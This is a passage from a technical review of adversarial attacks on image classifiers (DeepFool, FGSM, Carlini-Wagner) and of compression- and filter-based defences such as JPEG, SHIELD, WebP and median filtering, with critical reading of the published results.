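Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM and with the slower search that Szegedy's group used in 2013. They measured perturbations by normalized L2 dissimilarity.

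| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | Szegedy's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (0.8 s) | 0.047 (0.08 s) | not run |

DeepFool matched or slightly improved on the older search in a small fraction of the time, usually needing fewer than three steps. On GoogLeNet, its perturbations were about 25 times smaller than FGSM's.

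The comparison overstates DeepFool's advantage over FGSM for two reasons. The researchers used a single FGSM perturbation size for a whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, so most images received a larger perturbation than they needed. They also measured L2 distance, which FGSM is not designed for. In L-infinity distance, the ratio of FGSM's perturbation size to DeepFool's fell from five to three on NIN, and from more than four to less than two on a CIFAR-10 LeNet.

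They then trained the networks for five more passes through the data, using only perturbed images. Training on DeepFool images increased the smallest perturbation DeepFool could find by about 50% on the MNIST networks and 40% on NIN. Training on FGSM images could lower that minimum, and raised NIN's error on unaltered images from 11.5% to 21.2%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that the FGSM perturbations were too large, since a big enough change can turn a written 1 into something that really looks like a 7. The gains from DeepFool images are less certain, because the researchers measured them with the attack they had used for training.

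The choice of attack used to measure robustness also changed the conclusion. When NIN was trained more gently on FGSM images, measuring with FGSM exaggerated the improvement and missed a loss of robustness after the first pass that DeepFool detected.

### The Carlini-Wagner objective

Carlini and Wagner wanted an attack strong enough to test defences, and they let the attacker choose the target class $t$. The direct formulation is to minimize the size of $\delta$ under the condition that $c(x+\delta) = t$. Gradient methods cannot handle that condition, because the label stays constant almost everywhere and jumps at the boundary. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a penalty:

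$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot m(x+\delta) \quad\text{such that all values of } x+\delta \text{ lie between 0 and 1}.$$

Here $c$ is a positive number (not the label function $c(x)$) that sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is a margin between logits:

$$m(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the third class as the target, the highest other logit exceeds the target's by 2, so the penalty is 2. The penalty shrinks as this gap narrows and, with the usual setting $\kappa = 0$, stays at zero once the target's logit equals or exceeds the others. Only the distance term then has a gradient, so the optimizer pulls the image back towards the original, as described in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). If the image crosses back over the boundary, the penalty becomes positive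 and pushes it out again. The search therefore settles close to the boundary at a point near the original image.

Szegedy's group had used almost the same formula with cross-entropy as the penalty. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so raising confidence in the target class still lowers the penalty after the label has changed.

### Why logits rather than probabilities

Carlini and Wagner tested seven penalties on 1,000 MNIST attacks. For a randomly chosen target class, the logit margin and cross-entropy both succeeded every time, but the average L2 distance was 3.47 with the logit margin and 4.35 with cross-entropy. Computing the margin from probabilities instead of logits reduced the success rate to 44%, and to 18% when the target was the hardest class to reach.

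The softmax function causes the problem. Suppose there are two classes and the target's logit is 14 below the other's. The target's probability is then about 0.0000008, and its slope with respect to the target's logit is also about 0.0000008, so raising that logit slightly hardly changes the probability. At the boundary the slope is 0.25, some 300,000 times steeper. The slope of the logit margin is the same in both places.

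This makes it impossible to find a good value of $c$ for a penalty based on the probabilities. Near the original image, $c$ must be very large for the penalty to outweigh the distance term. As the image moves away, the gradient of the penalty grows exponentially, and the same $c$ makes the optimizer move quickly towards the target class regardless of distance. For one of the penalties, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. The target's logit, by contrast, changed almost linearly along the line between the two images, with a correlation above 0.9.

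One penalty that used the logarithm of the target's probability did nearly as well as the logit margin, with an average distance of 3.58.

### Running the search

An optimizer may push pixel values below 0 or above 1. Carlini and Wagner prevent this by changing variables. They write each value of the altered image as

$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big).$$

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so $x'_i$ lies between 0 and 1 whatever the value of $w_i$. The optimizer can then adjust $w$ freely. The whole attack works as follows:

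1. Choose a target class and a value of $c$.
2. Minimize the objective over $w$ with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable.
3. If the search reached the target class, try a smaller $c$. If not, try a larger one. Narrow the range by binary search and keep the closest successful image.
4. Round the pixel values to whole steps of 1/255. If the rounded image no longer has the target label, adjust single values by trial until it does.

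On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. With $c$ above 1, it always succeeded, but with larger perturbations than necessary. The smallest successful $c$ gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98% of cases.

Ordinary gradient descent found equally small perturbations, so Adam only saves time. The well-known tanh change of variables also contributes little. With the logit margin, clipping the values after every step gave an average distance of 3.41, slightly smaller than the 3.47 with tanh. Most of the attack's strength comes from the penalty and the search over $c$.

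The rounding in the last step rarely affects the result of FGSM at a budget of 0.1. But a Carlini-Wagner perturbation may change many pixel values by less than one 8-bit level, so saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file can be enough to undo it.

In their tests of the penalties, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ for each image and ran Adam for 10,000 steps with each value. They estimate that their L2 and L-infinity attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though no attack took longer than a few minutes per image.

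### Versions for other distances

L0 distance counts how many pixels have changed, regardless of how much. It has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner reduce it by ruling out pixels one at a time. They run the L2 attack, then estimate how much each pixel contributed to its success by multiplying the pixel's change by the gradient of the penalty. They fix the least useful pixel at its original value and run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels. They repeat this until the L2 attack fails.

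L-infinity distance has a gradient, but only for the pixel value with the largest change. If two values have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, the optimizer reduces the first and lets the second grow, then does the reverse, and makes no progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalize every change above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\min_\delta \; c \cdot m(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(\delta_i - \tau,\, 0).$$

The threshold starts at 1. Whenever all changes are below it, the attack multiplies it by 0.9 and continues. The printed formula penalizes only increases, but the description implies that $\delta_i$ is the size of the change in either direction.

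Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack found smaller changes than DeepFool. They targeted every wrong class in turn and kept the easiest, which makes the result comparable with an untargeted attack. On CIFAR-10 the average L2 distance was 0.17, compared with 0.85 for their own implementation of DeepFool. The distances were 1.36 and 2.11 on MNIST, and 0.32 and 0.91 on Inception v3, where they tried a sample of 100 target classes instead of all 999.

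The L-infinity attack was not a comparable advance. Carlini and Wagner state that their methods need less distortion than earlier ones in every case, but on CIFAR-10 their attack needed an average distortion of 0.0092 for the easiest class, compared with 0.0078 for I-FGSM. They also write that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel value is enough to give an ImageNet picture any label, but the average distortion was that small only for the easiest class, at 0.004, or about one step of 1/255. It was 0.006 for a random class and 0.01 for the least likely class, so many pictures needed more than one step.

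### What a larger kappa buys and costs

With $\kappa = 0$, the target's logit only has to match the largest of the other logits. A larger $\kappa$ keeps the penalty active until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by $\kappa$. The target is then at least $e^\kappa$ times as probable as any other class, or about 150 times for $\kappa = 5$.

A larger $\kappa$ requires a larger perturbation. If the score of 20 in the linear example is the correct class's logit minus the target's, the smallest perturbation with $\kappa = 0$ has length 20/5 = 4. With $\kappa = 5$, the score must fall to −5, which requires a length of 25/5 = 5. With $\kappa = 20$, the length is 8, twice the minimum.

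In return, a higher $\kappa$ makes the adversarial image more resistant to interference. With DeepFool's 2% overshoot, shrinking the perturbation by 2% restores the original label in this example. The required reduction rises to 20% with $\kappa = 5$ and to half with $\kappa = 20$. Filters easily remove standard DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner perturbations because a small reduction is enough to restore the label.

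A larger $\kappa$ also improves transfer. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on different halves of the training data and tested adversarial images made for one network on the other. The success rate rose steadily with $\kappa$ and came close to 100% at about $\kappa = 20$.

The same value of $\kappa$ can mean different things for different networks. If one network's logits are ten times another's for every input, $\kappa = 20$ on the first is equivalent to $\kappa = 2$ on the second. Reporting $\kappa$ without the resulting perturbation size therefore leaves the strength of the attack unclear.

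Most researchers leave $\kappa$ at zero. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) calls zero the default and notes that it generally produces images close to the boundary. *DASH* (2025), a method for combining attacks, still calls it the usual choice. Setting $\kappa$ to zero is reasonable for measuring how far an image is from an undefended network's boundary, but it is a weak test of a filter.

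### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner built their attack to test defensive distillation, a training method from Papernot and colleagues that looked very promising at the time. Defensive distillation uses a softmax with a temperature $T$, which divides the logits by $T$ before converting them into probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, uses its probabilities as labels to train a second network with the same architecture at the same temperature, then runs the second network at $T = 1$.

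In the original MNIST tests, Papernot's group used an L0 attack that computes gradients from the probabilities. It succeeded 91% of the time at $T = 1$, 24% at $T = 5$ and 0.5% at $T = 100$.

Carlini and Wagner traced the failures to the size of the logits. During training, the second network has to produce logits about 100 times larger to compensate for the division by 100, and they stay large when the defender removes the division. The sum of their absolute values averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. With logits this large, the computer rounds the gradient after the softmax to zero, so the defence relied on gradient masking.

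The logit margin bypasses the softmax. With it, all three Carlini-Wagner attacks succeeded on every image. These are the average distances for random target classes:

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, where they also found no relation between temperature and the average L2 distance (a correlation of −0.05). On CIFAR-10, however, the L2 and L-infinity distances nearly doubled, which is more than the slight change they describe. The distilled network was still easy to fool, because the L-infinity distance was 0.023, less than 6/255.

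They also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients, by computing adversarial images on an ordinary MNIST network and testing them on a distilled one. Nearly all of the images transferred at $\kappa = 40$, twice the value needed between two ordinary networks. Carlini and Wagner recommend this kind of transfer as a second test for any defence, because it works even when the defence blocks gradients completely.

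Sources disagree about whether DeepFool works on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner report that it fails because the gradients of the probabilities are zero, while *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* lists it among the attacks that succeed. They probably differ because DeepFool can use either probabilities or logits. If it uses logits, making them all 100 times larger multiplies both the numerator and denominator of $d_k$ by 100, so the step stays the same.

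### The attacks under equal conditions

Papers that introduce a new attack usually compare it with others in a way that favours it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same rules, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For attacks that use a fixed maximum perturbation size, such as I-FGSM, it repeated the attack with different maximums to find the smallest that worked.

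For each image, they took the smallest perturbation that any attack had found. These minima give the test's lowest curve of accuracy against budget. An attack's optimality is 100% if its curve matches this one, and it falls as the area between the two curves grows. The table gives L2 optimality on CIFAR-10 for one well-performing implementation of each attack. The averages cover five networks, two of which the table does not list separately.

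| Attack | Undefended network | Trained on adversarial images | Defence that obscures gradients | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0% | 96.6% | 83.2% | 92.9% |
| I-FGSM, L2 version | 97.4% | 95.3% | 82.2% | 88.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.0% | 94.4% | 79.0% | 81.8% |
| DeepFool | 67.2% | 50.0% | 0.9% | 40.6% |
| One gradient step | 45.5% | 35.9% | 38.6% | 38.2% |

DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm) is a 2019 attack that uses the gradient only for the direction of a step and sets the length separately. DDN and the Carlini-Wagner attack perform almost equally well on the undefended network, but DDN is more reliable across defences. DeepFool is much weaker than either, and it is nearly useless against the defence that obscures gradients because a misleading gradient makes both its direction and its distance wrong.

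The limit on passes puts the Carlini-Wagner attack at a disadvantage, because Cinà and colleagues had to fit the whole search over $c$ into 2,000 passes, a small fraction of what Carlini and Wagner used. The results show how well the attack does with a fixed amount of computation, and a longer run might come closer to the best perturbations. DeepFool used far fewer passes than allowed. Its original code took about 4 forward and 24 backward passes per image on the undefended network.

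The attacks rank differently in L-infinity distance. I-FGSM averaged 94.6% across the five networks, FGSM 62.9%, one version of Carlini-Wagner 62.5% and DeepFool 46.8%. Repeating I-FGSM at several budgets is therefore a better way to find the smallest L-infinity perturbation than DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner, even though both were designed to search for small changes.

The L2 optimality of the Carlini-Wagner attack also varied with the library that supplied the code, from 65.3% to 96.0% on the undefended network. Two papers that report accuracy under "the Carlini-Wagner attack" may therefore have used attacks of very different strength.

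Nearly all the strongest attacks in the comparison ignore the size of the gradient and shorten their steps as they run. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues applied these techniques to Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD. Their variant, APGD-min, starts with an estimate of the distance to the boundary, much as DeepFool does. It then lowers the limit on the perturbation's size after each success and raises it after each failure, so one run yields a small perturbation without a separate search over limits.

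Their L2 combination joins APGD-min with two older attacks, ALMA and PDGD, and keeps the smallest perturbation for each image. They compared it with AutoAttack but not with DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner, so the evidence that it beats those two is indirect. In the test by Cinà and colleagues, ALMA reached 98.9% and PDGD 97.9% on the undefended network, both above Carlini-Wagner. On the network that obscures gradients, ALMA fell to 37.6%, while Carlini-Wagner reached 79.0%. A newer attack is therefore not always better, which is a good reason to combine several.

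### The four attacks compared

In their standard form, all four attacks use gradients of the classifier alone, without any preprocessing filter. The perturbation sizes in the table come from Carlini and Wagner, who searched for the smallest successful perturbation on each image and used the wrong class that was easiest to reach. The L-infinity sizes are not directly comparable with the much larger L2 sizes. Changing all 268,203 values of an Inception v3 image by 0.004 gives an L2 distance of about 2, several times the 0.32 of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

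| | FGSM | I-FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Largest loss within a budget | Largest loss within a budget | Smallest change of label | Smallest change to a chosen label |
| Usual distance | L-infinity | L-infinity | L2 | L2, with L0 and L-infinity versions |
| Targeted | Either | Either | No | Yes, or untargeted by taking the easiest class |
| Cost per image | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per step, often about 10 steps | A few steps, with one gradient per class compared | Thousands of steps, repeated for each value of $c$ |
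| Average size, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (L-infinity) | 0.0078 (L-infinity) | 0.85 (L2) | 0.17 (L2) |
| Average size, ImageNet | 0.004 (L-infinity) | 0.004 (L-infinity) | 0.91 (L2) | 0.32 (L2) |
| What the attacker must supply | Weights or a substitute, and a budget | Weights or a substitute, a budget and a step size | Weights or a substitute | Weights or a substitute, a target class and $\kappa$ |

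## JPEG compression as a defence

JPEG, a widely used format for photographs, makes files smaller by discarding detail that people hardly notice, and adversarial perturbations are also hard to notice. A JPEG defence compresses every incoming image, decompresses it and passes the result to the classifier.

### From pixels to rounded coefficients

The encoder first converts the red, green and blue values of each pixel into one brightness value, called luminance, and two colour values, called chrominance. Luminance is a weighted sum, $Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$. If an attacker raises only the blue value by 4, luminance rises by less than 0.5, and most of the change goes into chrominance.

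People see fine detail in brightness better than in colour, so the encoder usually stores colour at a lower resolution, which is called chroma subsampling. In the most common version, each square of 2 by 2 pixels keeps its four luminance values but shares one value for each chrominance channel, which reduces twelve numbers to six. A colour perturbation of +4, −4, +4 and −4 within one square averages to zero, while a perturbation of +4 in all four pixels is unchanged.

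Next, the encoder divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and subtracts 128 from each value. It then applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the 64 values $p(i,j)$ as 64 coefficients:

$$F(u,v) = \tfrac{1}{4}\,a(u)\,a(v)\sum_{i=0}^{7}\sum_{j=0}^{7} p(i,j)\cos\frac{(2i+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2j+1)v\pi}{16},$$

where $a(0) = 1/\sqrt{2}$ and $a(u) = 1$ otherwise. Each coefficient measures how much of a particular wave pattern the block contains. $F(0,0)$ is eight times the block's average, and larger values of $u$ and $v$ correspond to finer patterns. The DCT loses no information and preserves L2 length.

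The encoder then divides each coefficient by a step size $q(u,v)$ from a quantization table and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies by the same step size, so the coefficient becomes

$$\hat F(u,v) = q(u,v)\cdot\text{round}\!\left(\frac{F(u,v)}{q(u,v)}\right).$$

The encoder packs the whole numbers into a file without further loss. The decoder reverses the transform, enlarges the colour channels and converts the image back to red, green and blue. Apart from small rounding errors, JPEG therefore loses information only in subsampling and quantization.

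Suppose a coefficient is 42 and its step size is 10, so the decoder returns 40. If the attacker's perturbation moves the coefficient to 44, the decoder still returns 40, and the change disappears. If the perturbation moves it to 46, the decoder returns 50, and a change of 4 becomes a change of 10.

Rounding can leave the average size of a perturbation unchanged. If the step size is 10 and a coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between two multiples of 10, rounding removes a change of 4 in 60% of cases and increases it to 10 in the other 40%, so the average change is still 4. But the high-frequency coefficients of photographs cluster near zero, so rounding removes nearly every small perturbation to them. With a step size of 99, for example, a coefficient of 3 still rounds to zero unless the perturbation raises it to 49.5.

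### How the quality setting changes the step sizes

The user controls compression with a quality setting from 1 to 100. Debian's *jcparam.c*, a source file from the common JPEG library libjpeg, contains the usual rule. The library multiplies every entry of a standard table by a percentage $S$, where

$$S = \begin{cases} 5000/Q & \text{if } Q < 50,\\ 200 - 2Q & \text{if } Q \geq 50.\end{cases}$$

It rounds the results and keeps them between 1 and 255. At quality 50, the library uses the standard table as it is. At quality 90, the step sizes are about a fifth as large, and at quality 100 they are all 1. The default is 75. These are some of the resulting step sizes for luminance:

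| Quality | Block average | Middle frequency, $F(3,3)$ | Highest frequency, $F(7,7)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 | 3 | 6 | 20 |
| 75 | 8 | 15 | 50 |
| 50 | 16 | 29 | 99 |
| 20 | 40 | 73 | 248 |

The chrominance table is coarser, with 51 of its 64 entries at 99 for quality 50.

To compare these step sizes with an attack, suppose the attacker changes the luminance of every pixel in a block by 4 out of 255, with random signs. The 64 changes have an L2 length of $\sqrt{64}\times 4 = 32$. The DCT preserves this length and spreads the change over 64 coefficients, so a typical coefficient changes by 4.

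At quality 50, the smallest step size is 10, so a change of 4 cannot move any coefficient away from zero. At quality 90, a change of 4 is less than half a step for 39 of the 64 luminance coefficients, mostly those for fine patterns. At quality 100, rounding alters each coefficient by at most 0.5, so nearly all of the luminance perturbation remains.

The effect of JPEG compression on a perturbation depends on its pattern as much as its size. If the attacker brightens all 64 pixels in a block by 4, only the coefficient for the block average changes, rising by 32. This is exactly two quantisation steps at quality 50, so the perturbation survives in full. A fine checkerboard of +4 and −4 changes the highest-frequency coefficient by about 26. If that coefficient was originally zero, quality 50 removes the change, but quality 75 rounds it up to 50.

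### The case for compression

Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) give two reasons in *SHIELD* why JPEG should work. Attacks do not try to preserve the mix of frequencies found in ordinary images, so they tend to add high-frequency components, which JPEG removes. Rounding also makes it hard for an attacker to design a perturbation that survives compression. In the example above, every coefficient between 35 and 45 becomes 40, so the derivative of the output is zero there. At 45 the output jumps and has no derivative. The gradient therefore gives an attack on the complete system no useful direction.

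The argument that rounding makes JPEG compression a defence relies on gradient masking. It also does not apply when the attacker is unaware of the compression, because that attacker never differentiates through it.

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, reasoned that because most image datasets consist of JPEG files, networks learn from images within a restricted set, which they call the JPG subspace. A perturbation probably moves an image out of this set, into a region where training has not constrained the network, and compressing the image again might move it back.

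At a given quality setting, the possible coefficients form a grid, with fine spacing at low frequencies and coarse spacing at high ones, so the word "subspace" is slightly misleading. Compression moves an image to a nearby grid point, but an attacker can still reach many other grid points by changing the low frequencies.

### The first tests

Dziugaite's group tested JPEG compression on the ImageNet validation set with OverFeat, an early ImageNet network. They resized and cropped each image, attacked it with FGSM at a perturbation size of 1, 5 or 10 out of 255, and compressed the result at quality 75.

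| FGSM budget (0-to-255 scale) | Accuracy without JPEG | Accuracy with JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 58% | not listed |
| 1 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |

Compression restored 25 of the 35 percentage points of accuracy lost to the attack at a perturbation budget of 1, but only 8 of 49 at a budget of 10. Dziugaite and colleagues concluded that JPEG was far from a solution, because even their largest perturbations were barely visible to an untrained eye.

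They wrote that they did not yet understand why compression reversed small perturbations. The quantisation step sizes offer a partial explanation. A perturbation of 1 per pixel with random signs typically changes each luminance coefficient by 1, which is less than half of every step at quality 75. A change of 5 exceeds half a step for 13 of the 64 coefficients, and a change of 10 for 23. This is only a rough guide because FGSM's signs are not random, but it fits the sharp decline in the benefit of compression.

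Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any noise of the same strength would have the same effect as JPEG compression. They took the difference between each adversarial image and its compressed copy, shuffled the values randomly and added them to the adversarial image. At a budget of 1, this lowered accuracy from 23% to 7%, whereas JPEG compression raised it to 48%. The benefit therefore depends on which values JPEG changes and in which direction. They report no result for shuffled noise on unaltered images, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the noise itself.

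Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, varied the quality setting instead of fixing it at 75. They tested small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. More compression generally made FGSM and DeepFool less successful up to a point, after which their success rates rose again, probably because the compression itself was causing misclassifications.

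DeepFool's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell most steeply when Das and colleagues applied JPEG at quality 100, where rounding has very little effect. They suggest that DeepFool mainly alters colour, which subsampling blurs at every quality setting. Compressing the images without subsampling would test this. The result could also occur because DeepFool images lie close to the decision boundary.

According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a major limitation of JPEG compression is that strong compression lowers accuracy on unaltered images, while weak compression often fails to remove the perturbation. Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018) measured this loss of accuracy on 1,000 images with Inception v3 in *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*. They tuned each filter to perform best against an attacker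 who did not know about it, which for JPEG meant a quality setting of only 23. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.6% to 88.3%.

Their experiments are also relevant to the high-frequency explanation. A low-pass filter, which suppresses high frequencies everywhere, reduced clean accuracy to 85.5% and mostly did no better than JPEG against the attacks. JPEG performed best, followed by soft-thresholding, which breaks an image into localized wave patterns, removes the weak ones and shrinks the rest. Both methods keep strong fine detail, such as sharp edges, and discard weak fine detail, which may explain why they did better than the low-pass filter.

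### Retraining on compressed images

A network trained on high-quality images may treat compression artefacts as real features. In the 2017 study, Das and colleagues therefore retrained their networks on compressed images, which they called "vaccinating" the network. Retraining should allow stronger compression, which removes more of the perturbation, with a smaller loss of accuracy on clean images.

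Each dataset had nine networks, one trained at each JPEG quality from 100 down to 20 in steps of 10. Each network started from the weights of the previous one, which shortened training. The networks generally did best on images compressed at the quality they had trained on.

The nine networks then formed an ensemble. Each network classified the image at all nine qualities, and the ensemble output the most common label among the 81 predictions. The attacker computed the perturbations on the original network.

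| | Original network, no JPEG | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 82.88% | 83.19% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM ($\epsilon = 0.02$) | 28.97% | 79.57% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 27.44% | 82.71% |
| GTSRB, no attack | 97.83% | 98.59% |
| GTSRB, FGSM ($\epsilon = 0.08$) | 41.00% | 73.37% |
| GTSRB, DeepFool | 68.19% | 91.70% |

These gains are large, but they combine the effects of compression, retraining and voting. The retrained networks also had different weights from the network under attack, so the perturbations had to transfer between networks as well as survive compression.

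The DeepFool result on traffic signs is a weak test of JPEG compression. DeepFool normally continues until the label changes, so an accuracy of 68.19% without a defence means the attack failed on most images. This may be because Das and colleagues used only attack settings whose perturbations were not obvious to a viewer.

The 2018 study repeated the retraining on ImageNet with a ResNet-v2 50, a 50-layer network, and tested it against FGSM at budgets from 0 to 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. For the larger perturbations, retraining raised accuracy by more than seven percentage points compared with JPEG alone. The attacker again had only the original weights, so some of this gain may come from the attack transferring imperfectly to the retrained network rather than from that network's greater tolerance of JPEG artefacts.

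### SHIELD: random quality and four votes

SHIELD combines retraining and voting with a randomized form of JPEG. For each 8 by 8 block, it picks a quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80 at random and uses the corresponding quantization table. This is equivalent to compressing the whole image at all four qualities and taking each block from a randomly chosen version. Lower qualities remove more of the perturbation but also more of the picture.

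Das and colleagues call this stochastic local quantization, and it is meant to prevent the attacker from predicting the exact transformation. Their 299 by 299 pixel images each contain 1,444 blocks, counting partial blocks at the edges, so an attacker cannot guess the full pattern of qualities. However, each block has only four possible treatments, so an attacker may be able to design a perturbation that works reasonably well under all of them.

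Four networks, retrained at JPEG qualities 20, 40, 60 and 80, classify the randomized image and vote on the label. Das and colleagues compared this ensemble with two larger ones, each with eight networks retrained at qualities from 20 to 90. Each network voted only at its own quality in one ensemble and at all eight qualities in the other. The table shows accuracy under FGSM for several perturbation budgets on the 0-to-255 scale.

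| FGSM budget | SHIELD (4 votes) | Eight networks, own quality (8 votes) | Eight networks, all qualities (64 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.11% | 73.54% | 73.90% |
| 2 | 66.30% | 67.06% | 67.72% |
| 4 | 59.29% | 59.86% | 60.13% |
| 6 | 53.60% | 53.91% | 54.44% |
| 8 | 48.63% | 49.40% | 49.84% |

The original network was 75.59% accurate on unaltered images, so SHIELD lowers accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points when there is no attack. Using sixteen times as many votes raises accuracy by less than two points at any budget, so the size of the ensemble matters little, at least against this attack. The comparison does not show whether randomization helps, because an attacker who doesn't know about the compression cannot exploit a fixed quality setting either.

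SHIELD claims to eliminate up to 94% of black-box attacks. That figure is the share of lost accuracy it restored against DeepFool, whose small perturbations are easy to remove. The attackers in these tests had access to the original network but not the retrained ones.

JPEG compression has the advantage of speed. Compressing 50,000 ImageNet images at quality 80 took at most 107 seconds on a desktop computer, or about 2 milliseconds per image. SHIELD's randomized compression took 150 seconds, not counting the additional networks. Das and colleagues also entered a simpler version, with three fixed quality settings and no retraining or random blocks, in a 2017 competition on adversarial defences. It ranked 16th out of more than 100 entries.

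### JPEG2000 and WebP

JPEG processes each block of an image separately, so strong compression leaves visible edges between blocks. JPEG2000 avoids this by using a wavelet transform, which does not require dividing the image into small blocks. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (Aydemir, Temizel and Temizel, 2018) compared the two formats on 1,000 ImageNet images with Inception v3.

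At the strongest compression the software allowed, JPEG2000 preserved more accuracy than JPEG. Under FGSM with a budget of 5, accuracy was 63.4% with JPEG2000, 47.5% with JPEG and 22.1% without compression. Under I-FGSM with a budget of 15, the figures were 51.1%, 22.9% and 1.6%. However, the JPEG2000 files were smaller, at about 5 kilobytes compared with 9 to 11.5 for JPEG.

When Aydemir and colleagues matched the formats for distortion instead, the advantage nearly disappeared. Accuracy was higher with JPEG2000 in nine of sixteen comparisons and with JPEG in six, and one was a tie. They do not report accuracy on compressed images without an attack, so it is unknown how much such strong compression reduces accuracy on its own.

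WebP is a newer format from Google that smooths the edges between blocks. Wang, Wang and Yin (2019), in *An Efficient Pre-processing Method to Eliminate Adversarial Effects*, found that it restored the correct label for 76.39% of adversarial images at quality settings up to 50, compared with 71.21% for JPEG. Above 50, the two formats performed almost equally. Part of the difference may arise because the same quality number does not mean the same amount of compression in both formats.

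Wang and colleagues also flipped each image from left to right. They used only images that the network had originally classified correctly, so perfect recovery would be 100%.

| Defence | I-FGSM, larger budget | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebP | 48.18% | 74.48% | 81.63% |
| Flip | 56.20% | 71.03% | 79.59% |
| WebP and flip | 78.83% | 86.90% | 89.80% |

Flipping the image worked about as well as WebP, although it only moves the perturbation to places where the network's weights no longer match it. A high recovery rate is therefore weak evidence that a filter has removed the perturbation, and JPEG may also work partly by disturbing a finely tuned pattern. An attacker who knows about the flip can easily counter it by computing the perturbation on the flipped image.

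### What the defence assumes about the attacker

In most of these tests, the attacker did not know about the compression and computed the perturbation on a classifier without it. Shaham and colleagues also tested attacks designed with full knowledge of the filter. Wang and colleagues call their attacks white-box, although their attacker did not account for the preprocessing.

The 2018 tests of SHIELD also used Carlini-Wagner with $\kappa = 0$, which leaves the images close to the decision boundary. Das and colleagues said that larger values took too much computing time. They also chose not to enlarge the Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool perturbations, as Guo's group had done, because these attacks are meant to find the smallest change.

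In 2017, Das and colleagues briefly considered an attacker who knows about the ensemble. They proposed that the defender switch to a different combination of JPEG qualities and quickly train new networks for it. This helps only if a perturbation designed for one set of qualities fails on another. The SHIELD paper cites an attack by Shin and Song that replaces JPEG's rounding with a differentiable approximation and optimizes a perturbation for several qualities at once. Das and colleagues doubted that this attack would work against SHIELD's random blocks, but they did not test it.

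## Median filtering and total-variation denoising as defences

Median filtering and total-variation denoising are general methods for removing noise from photographs. Both make neighbouring pixels more alike, but by different rules, so they remove different perturbations.

### The median filter

A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the values in a small window centred on it. In a 3 by 3 window, the median is the fifth of the nine sorted values. On a colour image, the filter usually treats red, green and blue separately.

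Suppose a pixel has the value 101, its neighbours have similar values, and an attacker changes the pixel to 255:

$$\begin{pmatrix}100 & 102 & 101\\ 99 & 255 & 103\\ 98 & 100 & 102\end{pmatrix}$$

In order, the values are 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 102, 102, 103 and 255. The filter returns 101, as it would without the attack, while averaging the window would return 118. Even an attacker who changes four of the nine pixels cannot push the median outside the range of the other five.

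Now suppose the attacker raises all nine values by 4, including the 101 in the centre. Their order stays the same, so the median rises from 101 to 105 and the perturbation passes through the filter unchanged.

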